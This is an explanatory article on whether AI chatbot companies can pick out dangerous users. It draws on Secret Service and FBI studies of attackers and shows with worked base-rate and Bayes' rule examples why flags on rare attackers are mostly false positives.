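# Can dangerous users of AI systems be identified? Attacker profiles, base rates and threat assessment

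## What are attacker profiles, threat assessment and user flagging?

Identifying dangerous users means picking out, from everyone who talks to an AI system, the few people who may go on to cause serious harm. Some chatbot companies already attempt this. They scan conversations automatically, send some to human reviewers, close accounts and occasionally inform the police. This is difficult because many people write about violence but very few of them intend any, and a novelist may ask the same question about a knife wound as someone planning a murder. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement from the maker of ChatGPT, lists fictional, historical, political and personal ways of talking about violence alongside potentially dangerous ones.

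ChatGPT had more than 800 million users and handled over 2.5 billion queries a day in spring 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported in *Mother Jones* (2026). A person with direct knowledge of the company's safety work told the magazine that flagged accounts were a tiny fraction of that activity. Very few cases are reported to the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's count of reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 as "more than 200". The company has to decide which users, if any, are dangerous, based on little more than what they typed. Its decisions came under much closer scrutiny after a user whose account it had banned killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

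Bodyguards, police forces and schools faced a similar difficulty long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Targeted violence

Targeted violence is violence in which the attacker chooses the target beforehand, so a fight that breaks out in a corridor does not count. The definition comes from the US Secret Service, the agency that guards the president. *Evaluating Risk for Targeted Violence in Schools* (Reddy, Borum and colleagues, 2001) applied it to school shootings. The target may be a person, an institution or a building, such as the federal building in Oklahoma City that Timothy McVeigh bombed. An attack still counts if the shooter misses or the intended victim is elsewhere.

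Everyday aggression at school, such as fighting, is common, which makes it fairly easy to predict. According to figures that Reddy and colleagues cite, a student's odds of getting into a physical fight in American schools in 1996 were about 1 in 8. The odds of dying at school by homicide or suicide were no greater than 1 in a million over three school years in the late 1990s.

The causes may differ as well as the frequency. Reddy and colleagues cite studies in which juveniles whom psychologists evaluated after a homicide were less likely than those evaluated after a theft to have a history of mental health problems, earlier arrests or trouble adjusting to school. Those studies covered juvenile homicide in general rather than planned attacks, so they are indirect evidence, but they suggest that a method good at spotting troublesome teenagers could miss the ones who kill.

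### Two kinds of profile

The word "profiling" covers two practices that work in opposite directions. In crime-scene profiling, which the FBI's Behavioral Science Unit developed, investigators use the evidence from a crime to infer what sort of person probably committed it, then use that description to narrow a list of suspects.

A prospective profile is a list of traits that past attackers had in common, used to predict who might commit a future crime. Assessors compare people with the list and treat a closer match as greater cause for concern. They can use it to search for possible attackers among people who have done nothing to attract attention, or to judge a person who has.

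Reddy and colleagues found limited empirical support for crime-scene profiling, but no data showing that prospective profiling could identify future perpetrators of any type of crime. The FBI based its profile of the school shooter on six shootings, when other researchers had counted nearly 40. In 1975 the widely accepted profile of a presidential assassin was a slightly built man between 20 and 40, born abroad, unemployed, solitary and deluded. Sara Jane Moore, who shot at President Gerald Ford that year, did not fit it. She was a stocky woman in her mid-forties, born in the United States, with a son, a full-time job as an accountant and no history of delusions.

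Profiles can also draw attention to the wrong facts. Reddy and colleagues imagine a school administrator who worries about a student because he wears a black trench coat like those of the killers at Columbine High School. Another student's asking friends where to get a gun fits the popular picture of a school shooter less closely, but it is much better evidence of danger.

### Threat assessment

Threat assessment is the investigation of a person whose behaviour or communications have drawn attention, to judge whether they are moving towards an attack. Its purpose is to prevent the attack, so the investigation leads to a plan to monitor the person, help them or intervene.

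The Secret Service built the method on its own study of American assassins. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000), a guide for local police, gives examples of how a case might begin. In one, a man reports that a tenant in his building has covered her walls with posters of a film actor and has said that she and the actor will both be dead in a week. The investigator then tries to establish what the woman has done and what she intends, rather than how closely she resembles earlier attackers, and checks her account against what other people know.

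Practitioners distinguish making a threat from posing one. People make a threat when they say they will do harm, and pose one when they intend harm and are developing the capacity to do it. Many people who make threats pose none, and some who pose a serious threat never announce it to the target. A system that reacts only to threatening language will therefore flag people who pose no threat and miss some who do.

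Threat assessors also see many harmless people. Fein and Vossekuil write that the overwhelming majority of cases that reach the police do not end in attacks. But Reddy and colleagues argue that prevention makes different demands from prediction, which requires the assessor to be right about whether a given teenager will turn violent. To prevent violence, an assessor can find the teenager a counsellor or a mentor without settling that question, and this does little damage if the teenager was never going to hurt anyone.

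### Flags, referrals and classifiers

A flag is an automated mark that sends a conversation or an account for further action or review. The consequences range from trivial to serious. In its guide for developers, OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending the request to a reviewer or intervening with the account that sent it. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced at the end of October 2026 that ChatGPT would become able to end a chat in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several chats had been ended this way. The safeguards were to start rolling out within weeks.

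A referral is a company's report of a user to the police or another outside body. OpenAI says that before any referral, trained reviewers read the flagged material in context, dismiss most of what is harmless and pass the worrying cases up for closer investigation. A mistaken referral can be more serious than a mistaken flag because it may bring police to a harmless user's home, while a flag may only mean some loss of privacy when a reviewer briefly reads the material.

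Classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, do much of the flagging. Two kinds are easy to confuse: content classifiers, which label what a message or conversation contains, and user-risk classifiers, which estimate whether a person will go on to cause serious harm.

OpenAI's moderation model is a content classifier. A developer sends it text or an image, and it returns a score for each of 13 categories. One category, according to OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page, covers harassment that also includes "violence or serious harm towards any target". Anyone can check such a label by reading the text. A content classifier still measures text when its output is called a risk score. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents a classifier of this kind, with a worked example in which an answer full of violent methods scores 94. That score, which takes no account of the person who asked,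 is a baseline of 80 for highly detailed methods plus 14 points for factors such as how much of the answer they fill.

Software offered to American schools around 2000 is an early example of a user-risk classifier. It compared facts about a student with supposedly thousands of known cases and produced a decision about the risk. Reddy and colleagues objected that the stored cases could not have been targeted school attacks, because far fewer had occurred.

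Violence is harder to infer than age because a wrong prediction is harder to disprove. OpenAI's age-prediction system also relies on signals such as behaviour, but an adult whom it wrongly treats as a teenager can correct the error by confirming their age through an outside verification company. A user wrongly flagged as dangerous has no equivalent way to prove that they will not attack anyone in the future.

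Published safety categories focus mostly on content. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined 174 categories from 17 classifiers, benchmarks and policies. Thirty had definitions too vague to classify. Of the other 144, 104 described the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's own state or the effect on the user. Fourteen of the 25 intent categories come from Anthropic's usage policy, which sets rules for customers but is not a detection tool. The audit covers only published categories, so companies may also have internal models that score users.

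Reviewing a whole account does not by itself turn content classification into prediction either. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how the company investigates patterns of violations and may then act against the account. Such a pattern records what someone has already typed. Using it to forecast what they will do offline is a further step, which some researchers warn against. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a proposal for detecting risk factors for psychological harm in chatbot conversations, applies its detectors only to the AI's responses and cautions against using the results to judge specific users.

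In March 2026, a Mother Jones reporter tested ChatGPT by asking how to keep a common rifle from jamming, and received a detailed seven-point list. The question is harmless from a journalist or a sport shooter, but it could be preparation for an attack if the person asking knows that jammed guns have made some mass shootings less deadly. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) makes the general point that one request can be harmless or harmful depending on its context. It adds that safety systems usually infer the context from the request itself, where a user can easily fake it.

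OpenAI's reviewers decide whether flagged activity breaks the company's rules and whether it "indicates that a user may carry out an act of violence". They can see rule-breaking in the activity itself, but any violence would happen later and mostly out of the company's sight.

### Counting the errors

A small invented example supplies the remaining terms. Suppose that 1,000 people use a service and that 10 of them will commit an attack within the next year. The base rate is the share of a population that will do the thing in question in a stated period, here 1 in 100. The company runs a detector over all 1,000 users, with these results:

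| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will attack | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of attackers that the detector flags, which here is 8 of 10, or 80 per cent. The 2 attackers it misses are false negatives. Specificity is the share of harmless people that it leaves unflagged, which here is 891 of 990, or 90 per cent. The 99 it flags are false positives.

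A reviewer who opens a flagged user's file wants to know how likely that person is to be an attacker. This is the positive predictive value, or PPV, the share of flagged people who are attackers. Here it is 8 out of 107, a little over 7 per cent. The detector catches most attackers and clears nine in ten harmless people, but harmless people outnumber attackers 99 to 1, so the tenth who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the attackers who are caught. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when attackers are this rare, because a detector that never flagged anybody would be right about 990 people in 1,000, while this one is right about 899.

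Whether a flag is a false positive depends on what the detector is for. A content classifier is correct to flag a novelist's stabbing scene as violent, but the same flag is a false positive if the company treats it as a sign that the novelist will stab someone. A good error rate for a content classifier is therefore not evidence that its flags identify dangerous people.

### Two arguments against prediction

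The first argument against flagging users as dangerous is that attackers have no common profile. Fein and Vossekuil state that the people who attacked American public figures, or came close to it, did not fit any one descriptive or demographic profile, or even several. A classifier trained on past attackers can work only if attackers share a feature, or a combination of features, that other people lack.

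The other argument is that attacks are too rare to predict, even if attackers did have something in common. Reddy and colleagues argued that the base rate of targeted school violence was too low for any statistical formula to be reasonably accurate, whatever risk factors research might find. A Fortune article (2026) on whether AI companies should have a duty to warn raises a similar worry about chatbots. Predicting violence is hard even for trained clinicians, who see dozens of patients. The platforms have hundreds of millions of users, and their moderators are not clinicians.

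However, Reddy and colleagues did not think the rarity of school shootings excused anyone from acting on a particular case. They wrote that a school could not reasonably use that rarity as a reason to ignore a student who had recently acquired a weapon and had told several friends to stay away from the library at nine o'clock on Friday.

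## What did the Secret Service find when it looked for a profile of attackers?

The claim that attackers fit no profile comes mainly from the Exceptional Case Study Project, the study of American assassins on which the Secret Service built threat assessment. Robert Fein, a psychologist who worked with the agency in the mid-1980s, explained how the study began in a public-radio report, KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011). Within 18 months, the agency dealt with four serious threats to President Ronald Reagan or Vice President George H. W. Bush. In two cases, people with weapons and an intent to kill came to public events. The incidents, which the news media did not report, alarmed the agency's leaders, who wanted to know more about how such people behave.

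Fein and Bryan Vossekuil, a Secret Service agent, began the project in 1992 with the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice. They tried to include everyone who had attacked or come close to attacking a prominent American official or public figure since 1949, and found 83 people. Of these, 43 had carried out an attack. The other 40 were "near-lethal approachers", whose behaviour suggested they were preparing an attack and might have gone through with it if nobody had intervened. An example is someone who acquires a weapon and travels to where they believe the target is.

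These 83 people were responsible for 74 attacks and near-lethal approaches between 1949 and 1996. Sixty-seven acted alone and 16 belonged to groups, which carried out six of the attacks. The targets included presidents, members of Congress, federal judges, business executives and celebrities. The U.S. Secret Service's *National Threat Assessment Center* page, which gives a total of 73 incidents up to 1995, lists the sources as investigative reports, criminal justice and medical records, and in-depth interviews. Fein recalled telling prisoners that they were among the few experts on the subject, and said that most were glad to talk. People in prison may misremember their motives or make them sound better, so the researchers combined the answers with the written records.

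The researchers had seven questions. They asked how the person arrived at the idea of assassination and moved from the idea to action, what the motive was, how the person chose a target, and how they planned the attack. They also asked what the person communicated to anyone beforehand, whether symptoms of mental illness played a part, and whether particular life experiences did. Most of these questions concern what people thought and did before an attack, so the project produced much more than a list of personal characteristics.

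### Profiles, mental illness and threats

Fein and Vossekuil told police that their results corrected three popular beliefs: that assassins fit a profile, that they are mentally ill, and that people who make direct threats are the most likely to attack.

The study's subjects were between 16 and 73 years old, and almost half had attended college or graduate school. Other people described about two-thirds of them as socially isolated. Most had a history of angry outbursts, but only half had a history of physical violence, and few had been arrested for violent crimes or crimes involving weapons. An investigator who searched for people with such an arrest record would have missed most of the group.

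The *Reason* magazine article *Just Your Typical Would-Be Assassin* gives more counts from the version of the study published in a scientific journal in 1999. Of the 83 people, 71 were men, 63 were white, 47 had no children and 41 had never married. About half were unemployed at the time. Several of these features applied to only about half the group, so a profile that required one of them, such as never having married, would leave out the other half.

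The evidence on mental illness is less clear-cut. Fein and Vossekuil concluded that illness only rarely plays a key role. But according to KUNC, 44 per cent of the subjects had a history of depression, 43 per cent had a history of delusional ideas and 21 per cent heard voices. The researchers accepted that mental illness was more common among attackers than in the general public, but they argued that in almost every case the attack was a means to an end, such as fame, revenge or attention to a grievance. One would-be attacker said that he would have voted for his target if he had not been in jail for trying to kill him. Most of the seriously ill subjects could still plan. Whether illness played a "key role" in such cases is a judgement about causes, and other researchers could read the same files differently.

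None of the 43 people who carried out an attack had sent a direct threat to the target beforehand. Among all 83 subjects, fewer than one in ten had directly threatened the target or contacted a law enforcement agency with a threat. Yet two-thirds had said something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or written something in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack. Threat assessors call this leakage.

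Direct threats may still be a sign of danger. Police investigate people who threaten a president, and they may stop some of those who are serious. Anyone stopped early enough would not appear among the 43 attackers. Fein and Vossekuil wrote that a prompt response to threats may have prevented or deterred many people from acting.

### Sara Jane Moore and the 1975 profile

As Reddy and colleagues pointed out, the profile accepted in 1975 would have missed Sara Jane Moore, who shot at President Ford that year. But according to Time's *The Shooting*, she telephoned a San Francisco police inspector two days before the attack and said she was going to Stanford to "test" the system. The inspector knew that Ford was due to speak there. Officers then found an unloaded revolver and eleven cartridges in her purse and two boxes of ammunition in her car. They confiscated the gun and asked the Secret Service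 whether to hold her. A senior police officer told Time that the agents said this was unnecessary and that they would talk to her. The agents interviewed her and let her go, and she then bought another revolver, which she fired at Ford.

Moore's case therefore counts against profiles, but it also shows that assessing people by their behaviour can fail. Her behaviour had brought her to official attention, which her age and build never would have done, and the people who assessed her still misjudged the danger.

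Time's *Security*, a contemporary article on protecting the president, argued instead that Moore fitted the usual pattern for assassins, as did Lynette Fromme, who had tried to kill Ford earlier the same month. According to the article, a potential assassin feels rejected by his parents and looks for a larger, paternalistic group to join. Moore had served in the Women's Army Corps, and Fromme had belonged to the cult leader Charles Manson's "family". But a description loose enough to fit both women in hindsight would also fit many army veterans.

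Six years later, in 1981, John Hinckley shot Reagan. He was 25, and psychiatrists were astonished at how closely he matched their stereotype of an assassin. Pringle's *Hinckley fits classic profile of assassins* listed its main points: an age between 20 and 30, usually an elder brother, failure to find a regular job or a relationship, and a history of mental instability combined with enough competence to carry out a plan. Thousands of other young Americans must have fitted the same description without shooting anyone.

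*Threat Assessment* (Borum, Fein and colleagues, 1999) points out that the vast majority of people who fit any given profile of an attacker will never attack, and that some attackers fit no known profile. Hinckley's case illustrates the first problem and Moore's the second. Loosening a profile to include people like Moore makes the first problem worse, because more harmless people will then fit it.

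### Later studies of attackers

The Secret Service did a similar study of school shootings after the attack at Columbine High School in 1999. Its Safe School Initiative, run with the US Department of Education, covered 37 attacks by 41 students between 1974 and May 2000. The researchers used police, school and court records and interviewed 10 of the attackers. They again found no profile. Almost every attacker had done something beforehand that seriously concerned at least one adult, and before most of the attacks other students knew what was going to happen but did not tell an adult. Like the assassins, the attackers rarely threatened their targets directly.

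A second school study covered 41 attacks between 2008 and 2017. Randall's summary for school boards, *7 takeaways from U.S. Secret Service report on targeted school violence* (2019), repeats the conclusion that there is no profile of a school attacker, although some patterns are evident. For example, half of the attackers had shown an unusual or concerning interest in violent topics, such as Columbine or Nazism.

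The agency has since studied mass attacks in general. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020 that each injured or killed at least three people. SDM's *U.S. Secret Services National Threat Assessment Center Releases Report* (2023) gives the number of attackers as 180. The attacks took place in businesses, schools, places of worship and open spaces. A grievance motivated half of the attackers, and over half had experienced symptoms of mental illness. Three-quarters had behaved or communicated in ways that worried other people. Many had made threats, but few of those who threatened their eventual target said where or when they would attack.

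The report states again that no profile exists, but journalists still drew one from it. The Daily Beast's *Secret Service Finds One Fourth of Mass Attackers Motivated by Conspiracy Theories* described the typical attacker as a 34-year-old man with personal grievances. That may be a fair description of the middle of the group, but it doesn't show how widely the attackers' ages varied, and it would be useless for picking an attacker out of a crowd.

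Researchers at the FBI and Worcester State University reached a similar result with different cases. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 people who had opened fire in populated places in the United States between 2000 and 2013, and concluded that demographics alone would not have made them readily identifiable. Planning was more consistent, with 77 per cent spending a week or longer on it. *Portrait of a Shooter*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, reports that 56 per cent had leaked their intentions and 62 per cent had shown signs of mental health problems. The FBI could verify a diagnosis for only 25 per cent, and a worried relative's impression is a different kind of evidence from a clinical finding.

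The FBI team's 63 shooters came from 160 incidents. Ellifritz explains in *Active Killer Pre-Attack Behavior* that the team selected the cases with the most police material. A large file usually means that detectives interviewed many people who knew the shooter. Shooters who kept to themselves may have smaller files, so leakage and other visible signs could be less common across all 160 incidents than among these 63 shooters.

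The forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and Molly Amman of the FBI later studied 56 cases of attacks on public figures between 1995 and 2015, involving 58 attackers, to learn what had changed since Fein and Vossekuil's work. In Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*, Meloy says their most striking finding was that only one attacker sought fame, which had been a motive in 38 per cent of the incidents in the earlier study. Some of the difference may come from the methods, since Meloy and Amman relied on public information while Fein and Vossekuil could ask prisoners about their motives. If the change is real, a profile based on the fame-seeking assassins of the 1970s and 1980s would have been out of date within a generation.

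The Secret Service and FBI studies reach similar conclusions about profiles, but they are not fully independent. Three of them come from the same Secret Service centre, which follows the approach Fein and Vossekuil developed. The FBI study comes from a different agency, though it also begins with people who have already attacked.

### What "no profile" means

Fein and Vossekuil denied only that descriptive facts about a person, such as age, education or employment, can pick out an assassin, not that attackers have things in common. The National Institute of Justice's *New Report Outlines Shared Traits of Potential Assassins* (1998), a press release for their guide, caused some confusion on this point by using "shared traits" in its headline. According to its first sentence, there was no specific profile, and what many assassins shared was certain behaviours.

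Although the Secret Service found no profile, attackers were not a random sample of the population. Men made up 71 of the 83 assassins and near-assassins. Since about half of all Americans are men, a man was roughly six times as likely as a woman to end up in the study. The share was even higher among the shooters the FBI studied, nine out of ten of whom were male, according to School Transportation News' *FBI Active Shooter Report Reveals a Troubling Different Image*. Being male is therefore a statistical risk factor, but it is useless for finding an attacker, because it leaves half the country under suspicion and rules out women such as Moore and Fromme.

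The behaviours that attackers shared were mostly the practical steps that an attack requires. A would-be assassin has to choose a target, find out where that person will be, obtain a weapon, study the security, and plan the attack and perhaps an escape. Most of the 83 people had done several of these things. *Preventing Assassination* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1997), the project's original report, reports that more than 40 per cent had also shown an interest in assassination before they acted. About half had considered more than one target. Arthur Bremer, who shot the Alabama governor George Wallace in 1972, seems from his diary to have first pursued President Richard Nixon.

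Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose their subjects. They counted people as near-lethal approachers because of behaviour such as acquiring a weapon and travelling to the target, so it is unsurprising that many had done these things. Anyone who shot a politician must also have obtained a gun first. The more useful finding is that these steps usually took weeks, months or even years, and that many attackers talked about their intentions while preparing, so other people had time to notice.

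Fein and Vossekuil also did not test whether a complicated combination of facts and behaviours could separate attackers from everyone else. Such a test would need information about people who never attacked anyone, and probably many more than 83 attackers. Their conclusion is good evidence against a checklist of personal traits, but weaker evidence against a statistical classifier that also uses what people do and write, because the researchers in these studies did not build one.

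### The missing comparison group

All of these studies start with attackers and look backwards, so they can show what share of attackers had a certain trait, but not what share of people with that trait go on to attack. The two are easy to confuse, but an investigator needs the second to judge how much to worry about someone who has the trait.

About two-thirds of the assassins and near-assassins, for example, were socially isolated. In a hypothetical region with 900,000 adults, three will attack someone in the coming year, and two of those three are isolated, in line with the study. The chance that an isolated adult will be one of the attackers depends on how common isolation is among all the other adults. The table gives three possibilities.

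| Share of all adults who are isolated | Chance that an isolated adult attacks | Chance that any other adult attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 810,000 |
| Two-thirds | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 80 per cent | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 180,000 |

If only 10 per cent of adults are isolated, an isolated person is 18 times as likely to attack as anyone else. If two-thirds are isolated, an isolated person is just as likely to attack as anyone else, and if 80 per cent are, less likely. In each case, a researcher who interviewed only the three attackers would find that two were isolated. The real share of isolated adults is probably closer to the top of the table than the bottom, but the evidence for that has to come from surveys of ordinary people. Even in the top row, 44,999 out of every 45,000 isolated adults attack nobody.

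The same gap affects the behaviours that threat assessment relies on. Three-quarters of the mass attackers had worried the people around them, but many people worry their families and colleagues without ever becoming violent. The U.S. Secret Service acknowledges that many of the behaviours in its report are not suspicious on their own, and that most people who show them will not commit an attack. It gives no figure for the share who do, and could not have calculated one from a sample made up entirely of attackers.

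Some behaviours are probably better signs of an attacker than any personal trait. Very few harmless people buy a gun and then follow a governor from one rally to the next, whereas many live alone or lose their jobs. This is an inference from common knowledge, because the attacker studies do not measure how harmless people behave.

Studying failed plots helps only a little. SchoolShooters.info's *Documents By Type*, an online collection of research, includes a report by Peter Langman and Frank Straub that compares 51 completed school attacks with 51 averted ones. This comparison may show why some plots are discovered in time, but since both groups consist of plots, it cannot show how students who plan an attack differ from those who only talk about violence or frighten their classmates.

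An assessor would benefit most from comparing people who came to the authorities' notice and later attacked with people who came to notice in the same way and did not. The Secret Service has records of many people in the second group. Borum and colleagues write that it investigates thousands of cases involving threats against the officials it protects, and that very few of the people who made those threats have ever tried to harm one of these officials.

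Research on letters to members of Congress comes closer to this design, because it includes people who wrote and then did nothing more. According to a 2004 review described by Reason, people whose letters contained a threat were less likely to later approach the politician in person. Researchers could not have found this by studying only the writers who made an approach. But approaching a politician is very different from attacking one, and most of the people who contacted members of Congress and later approached them wanted help with a personal problem.

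## How many harmless users would a detector flag, and when is it still worth running?

Even if researchers had the missing comparison group and built a very good detector from it, most of the people it flagged could still be harmless, because attackers are so rare. Psychologists explained this problem in the 1950s. Rosen, in *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), described how the rarity of suicide limits how well it can be predicted, and noted that the same limits apply to any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen, in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), examined the problem for psychological tests in general. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had seen colleagues confuse the chance that a patient with a given diagnosis shows a certain sign with the chance that a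 patient who shows the sign has the diagnosis. For a detector of attackers, the same mistake would be confusing its sensitivity (the chance that it flags an attacker) with its PPV (the chance that a flagged user is an attacker).

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the PPV from the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate:

PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

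The part before the division sign is the share of all users who are attackers and get flagged. The part after it adds the share who are harmless and get flagged, so the result is the share of flagged users who are attackers. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the base rate was 1 per cent, the sensitivity 80 per cent and the specificity 90 per cent. The rule gives 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.099), or a little over 7 per cent, which matches the table there. The calculation is short, but *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* cites repeated studies in which most physicians did not know how to do this calculation for a medical test.

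A second version of the rule uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 99.

Odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate (1 − specificity). It measures how many times more often the detector flags an attacker than a harmless person. In the small example it is 80 ÷ 10, or 8, so a flag raises the odds that a user is an attacker from 1:99 to 8:99.

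The odds version separates the strength of the evidence from the rarity of what is being detected. *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance* (Matthews, 2025) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. On its figures, a positive mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.5, but only about 0.5 per cent of the women screened have cancer, so about 4 per cent of those who test positive have it.

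### A billion users

A hypothetical chatbot has one billion users, of whom 1,000 will carry out an attack in the coming year, so the base rate is one in a million. This is probably not too low. The Secret Service counted 180 mass attackers in the United States over five years, or roughly one American in nine million each year. The hypothetical rate is about nine times as high, which allows for attacks that hurt fewer people.

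The detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, so it flags 900 of the 1,000 attackers. The table shows how many harmless people it flags at four levels of specificity.

| Specificity | Attackers flagged | Harmless users flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | about 10 million | 0.009% (1 in 11,000) |
| 99.9% | 900 | about 1 million | 0.09% (1 in 1,100) |
| 99.99% | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% (1 in 112) |
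| 99.9999% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

The detector in the first row is 99 per cent accurate, yet only one in 11,000 of its flags would be right. Education Next's *Predicting the Next School Shooting May Never Be Possible* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a 99 per cent accurate test wrongly flags 1,000 students while finding one future shooter among 100,000.

Catching more attackers would hardly help. If the detector in the third row caught all 1,000 attackers, its PPV would rise only from 0.9 to 1 per cent, because it would still flag 100,000 harmless people. Matthews gives a general rule: even when a method catches every true case, most of its alerts will be wrong unless its false-positive rate is lower than the base rate. In this example, the detector would have to flag fewer than one harmless user in a million for most of its alerts to be right.

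That is a very demanding standard. The detector in the third row already has a likelihood ratio of 9,000. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculate in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* that a ratio of 99 would raise a patient's risk from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and they doubt that tools for predicting suicide can achieve even that. They cite a review which put the best machine-learning methods at an odds ratio of about 12, and a detector's likelihood ratio cannot be higher than its odds ratio. With a likelihood ratio of 12, a flagged user in the billion-user example would have about a 12-in-a-million chance of being an attacker.

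A company can also calculate an upper limit on its own PPV without knowing who the attackers are, because it cannot flag more attackers than exist. If it flags 100,000 accounts in a year and has good reason to think that no more than 1,000 of its users will attack anyone, then at most 1 per cent of its flags can be right, however well the detector performed in tests.

### What the detector predicts

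The PPV depends heavily on the outcome the company is trying to predict. The next table keeps the detector from the third row (90 per cent sensitivity, 99.99 per cent specificity) and changes only the outcome. The first number of true cases is close to the American rate of mass attacks, the second is close to the worldwide homicide rate, and the third is a guess.

| Outcome in the coming year | True cases among a billion users | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
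|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass attack | 100 | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Any homicide | 50,000 | 45,000 | about 100,000 | 31% |
| Sending the chatbot a message that threatens someone | 1 million | 900,000 | about 100,000 | 90% |

No real detector would be equally good at all three. Many killings begin as quarrels and weren't planned even an hour earlier, so the killer's old conversations may contain no sign of them. A sensitivity of 90 per cent is therefore very hard to believe for homicide, but much easier to believe for threatening messages, because all the evidence is in the text.

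Threatening messages are also the only one of the three that a company can check immediately. A reviewer can read a sample of flagged messages and count how many contain a threat, then read a sample of unflagged ones to see what the classifier missed. To check a prediction of homicide, the company would have to wait a year and then find out which users had killed someone. If it had alerted the police in the meantime, it could not tell whether a flagged user who did nothing had always been harmless or had changed their mind after the police visited.

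One alternative is to predict something more common and easier to observe. Fanshawe and Fazel consider this for suicide, where researchers could predict self-harm or suicidal thoughts instead. They doubt whether clinicians would treat patients differently because of such a prediction, since most patients with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. Predicting threats raises the same difficulty. If a million users make threats and only 1,000 users will attack anyone, at most one in 1,000 of those who make threats is an attacker, even if every attacker makes a threat. The classifier in the table, with a PPV of 90 per cent for threats, would therefore have a PPV of at most 0.1 per cent for attacks.

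### Does rarity make an accurate detector impossible?

Reddy and colleagues argued that targeted school violence is so rare that no equation could ever be sensitive or specific enough to estimate whether a given student would attack. They accepted that statistical formulas do as well as clinicians or better in many other fields.

As a claim about arithmetic, this is wrong, because the low base rate limits the PPV and Reddy and colleagues attributed that limit to the sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of attackers the detector flags and specificity is the share of harmless people it clears, so neither depends on the base rate. If the billion users included only 10 future attackers, the same detector would still catch about nine of them and clear 99.99 per cent of everyone else, but its PPV would fall to about one in 11,000.

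*Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, by Vanderplas and Vanderplas, describes a counterexample. A rule combining three variables picked out 70 per cent of the true cases and wrongly flagged nobody, although the base rate was only 100 in 100,000. The paper argues that gross overprediction is a problem only for tests that rely on a single sign. That claim is too strong, because Bayes' rule also applies to tests that use three variables. Combining signs helps only if the combination is much rarer among harmless people than each sign is alone.

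But rarity makes a good detector harder to build. Fanshawe and Fazel mention a rule of thumb that researchers need at least ten true cases for each risk factor they examine, because with fewer they will find patterns that exist only in their own data. By that standard, the 41 students in the Safe School Initiative are enough for a formula with about four risk factors, and the 83 assassins and near-assassins are enough for about eight. Researchers often ignore the rule. Fanshawe and Fazel cite a machine-learning study that examined 2,978 risk factors with only 222 suicide events.

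They also calculate how many people a study needs to detect a risk factor that doubles the risk of an outcome. If the outcome affects 1 per cent of people without the factor, and half the population has the factor, the study needs more than 5,000 people. If only a tenth of the population has the factor, it needs more than 14,000. For an outcome that affects one person in a million, both figures would be roughly 10,000 times as large, because the study would still need about the same number of people with the outcome.

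No school district could run a study of 50 million people. A chatbot company with a billion users has enough users for one, but it lacks a reliable record of which of them attacked someone. It may learn this when the police trace an attacker's account or a journalist asks about one. Otherwise, it will probably count the attacker as harmless. A language model can recognise a threat without data on attackers, because its training text already contains plenty of threats. But somebody still has to identify which people went on to attack to find out how often those who write such messages do so.

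### Testing a detector on rare events

Rarity also makes a detector hard to test. Even if it makes no mistakes in a trial, its true error rate may be well above zero. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n, a rule that *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits to the statistician Hanley.

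The derivation of this "rule of three" is short. If the true error rate is r, the chance of getting through one case without an error is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n independent cases is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

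Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) ≈ −r, so r ≈ 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues applied the formula to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

Similarly, a detector that catches all 30 attackers in a test might still miss up to 10 per cent of attackers in general. To show that it misses no more than 1 per cent, the developers would need to test it on 300 attackers and catch them all. Fein and Vossekuil found only 83 people in almost half a century of American history who had attacked or come close to attacking.

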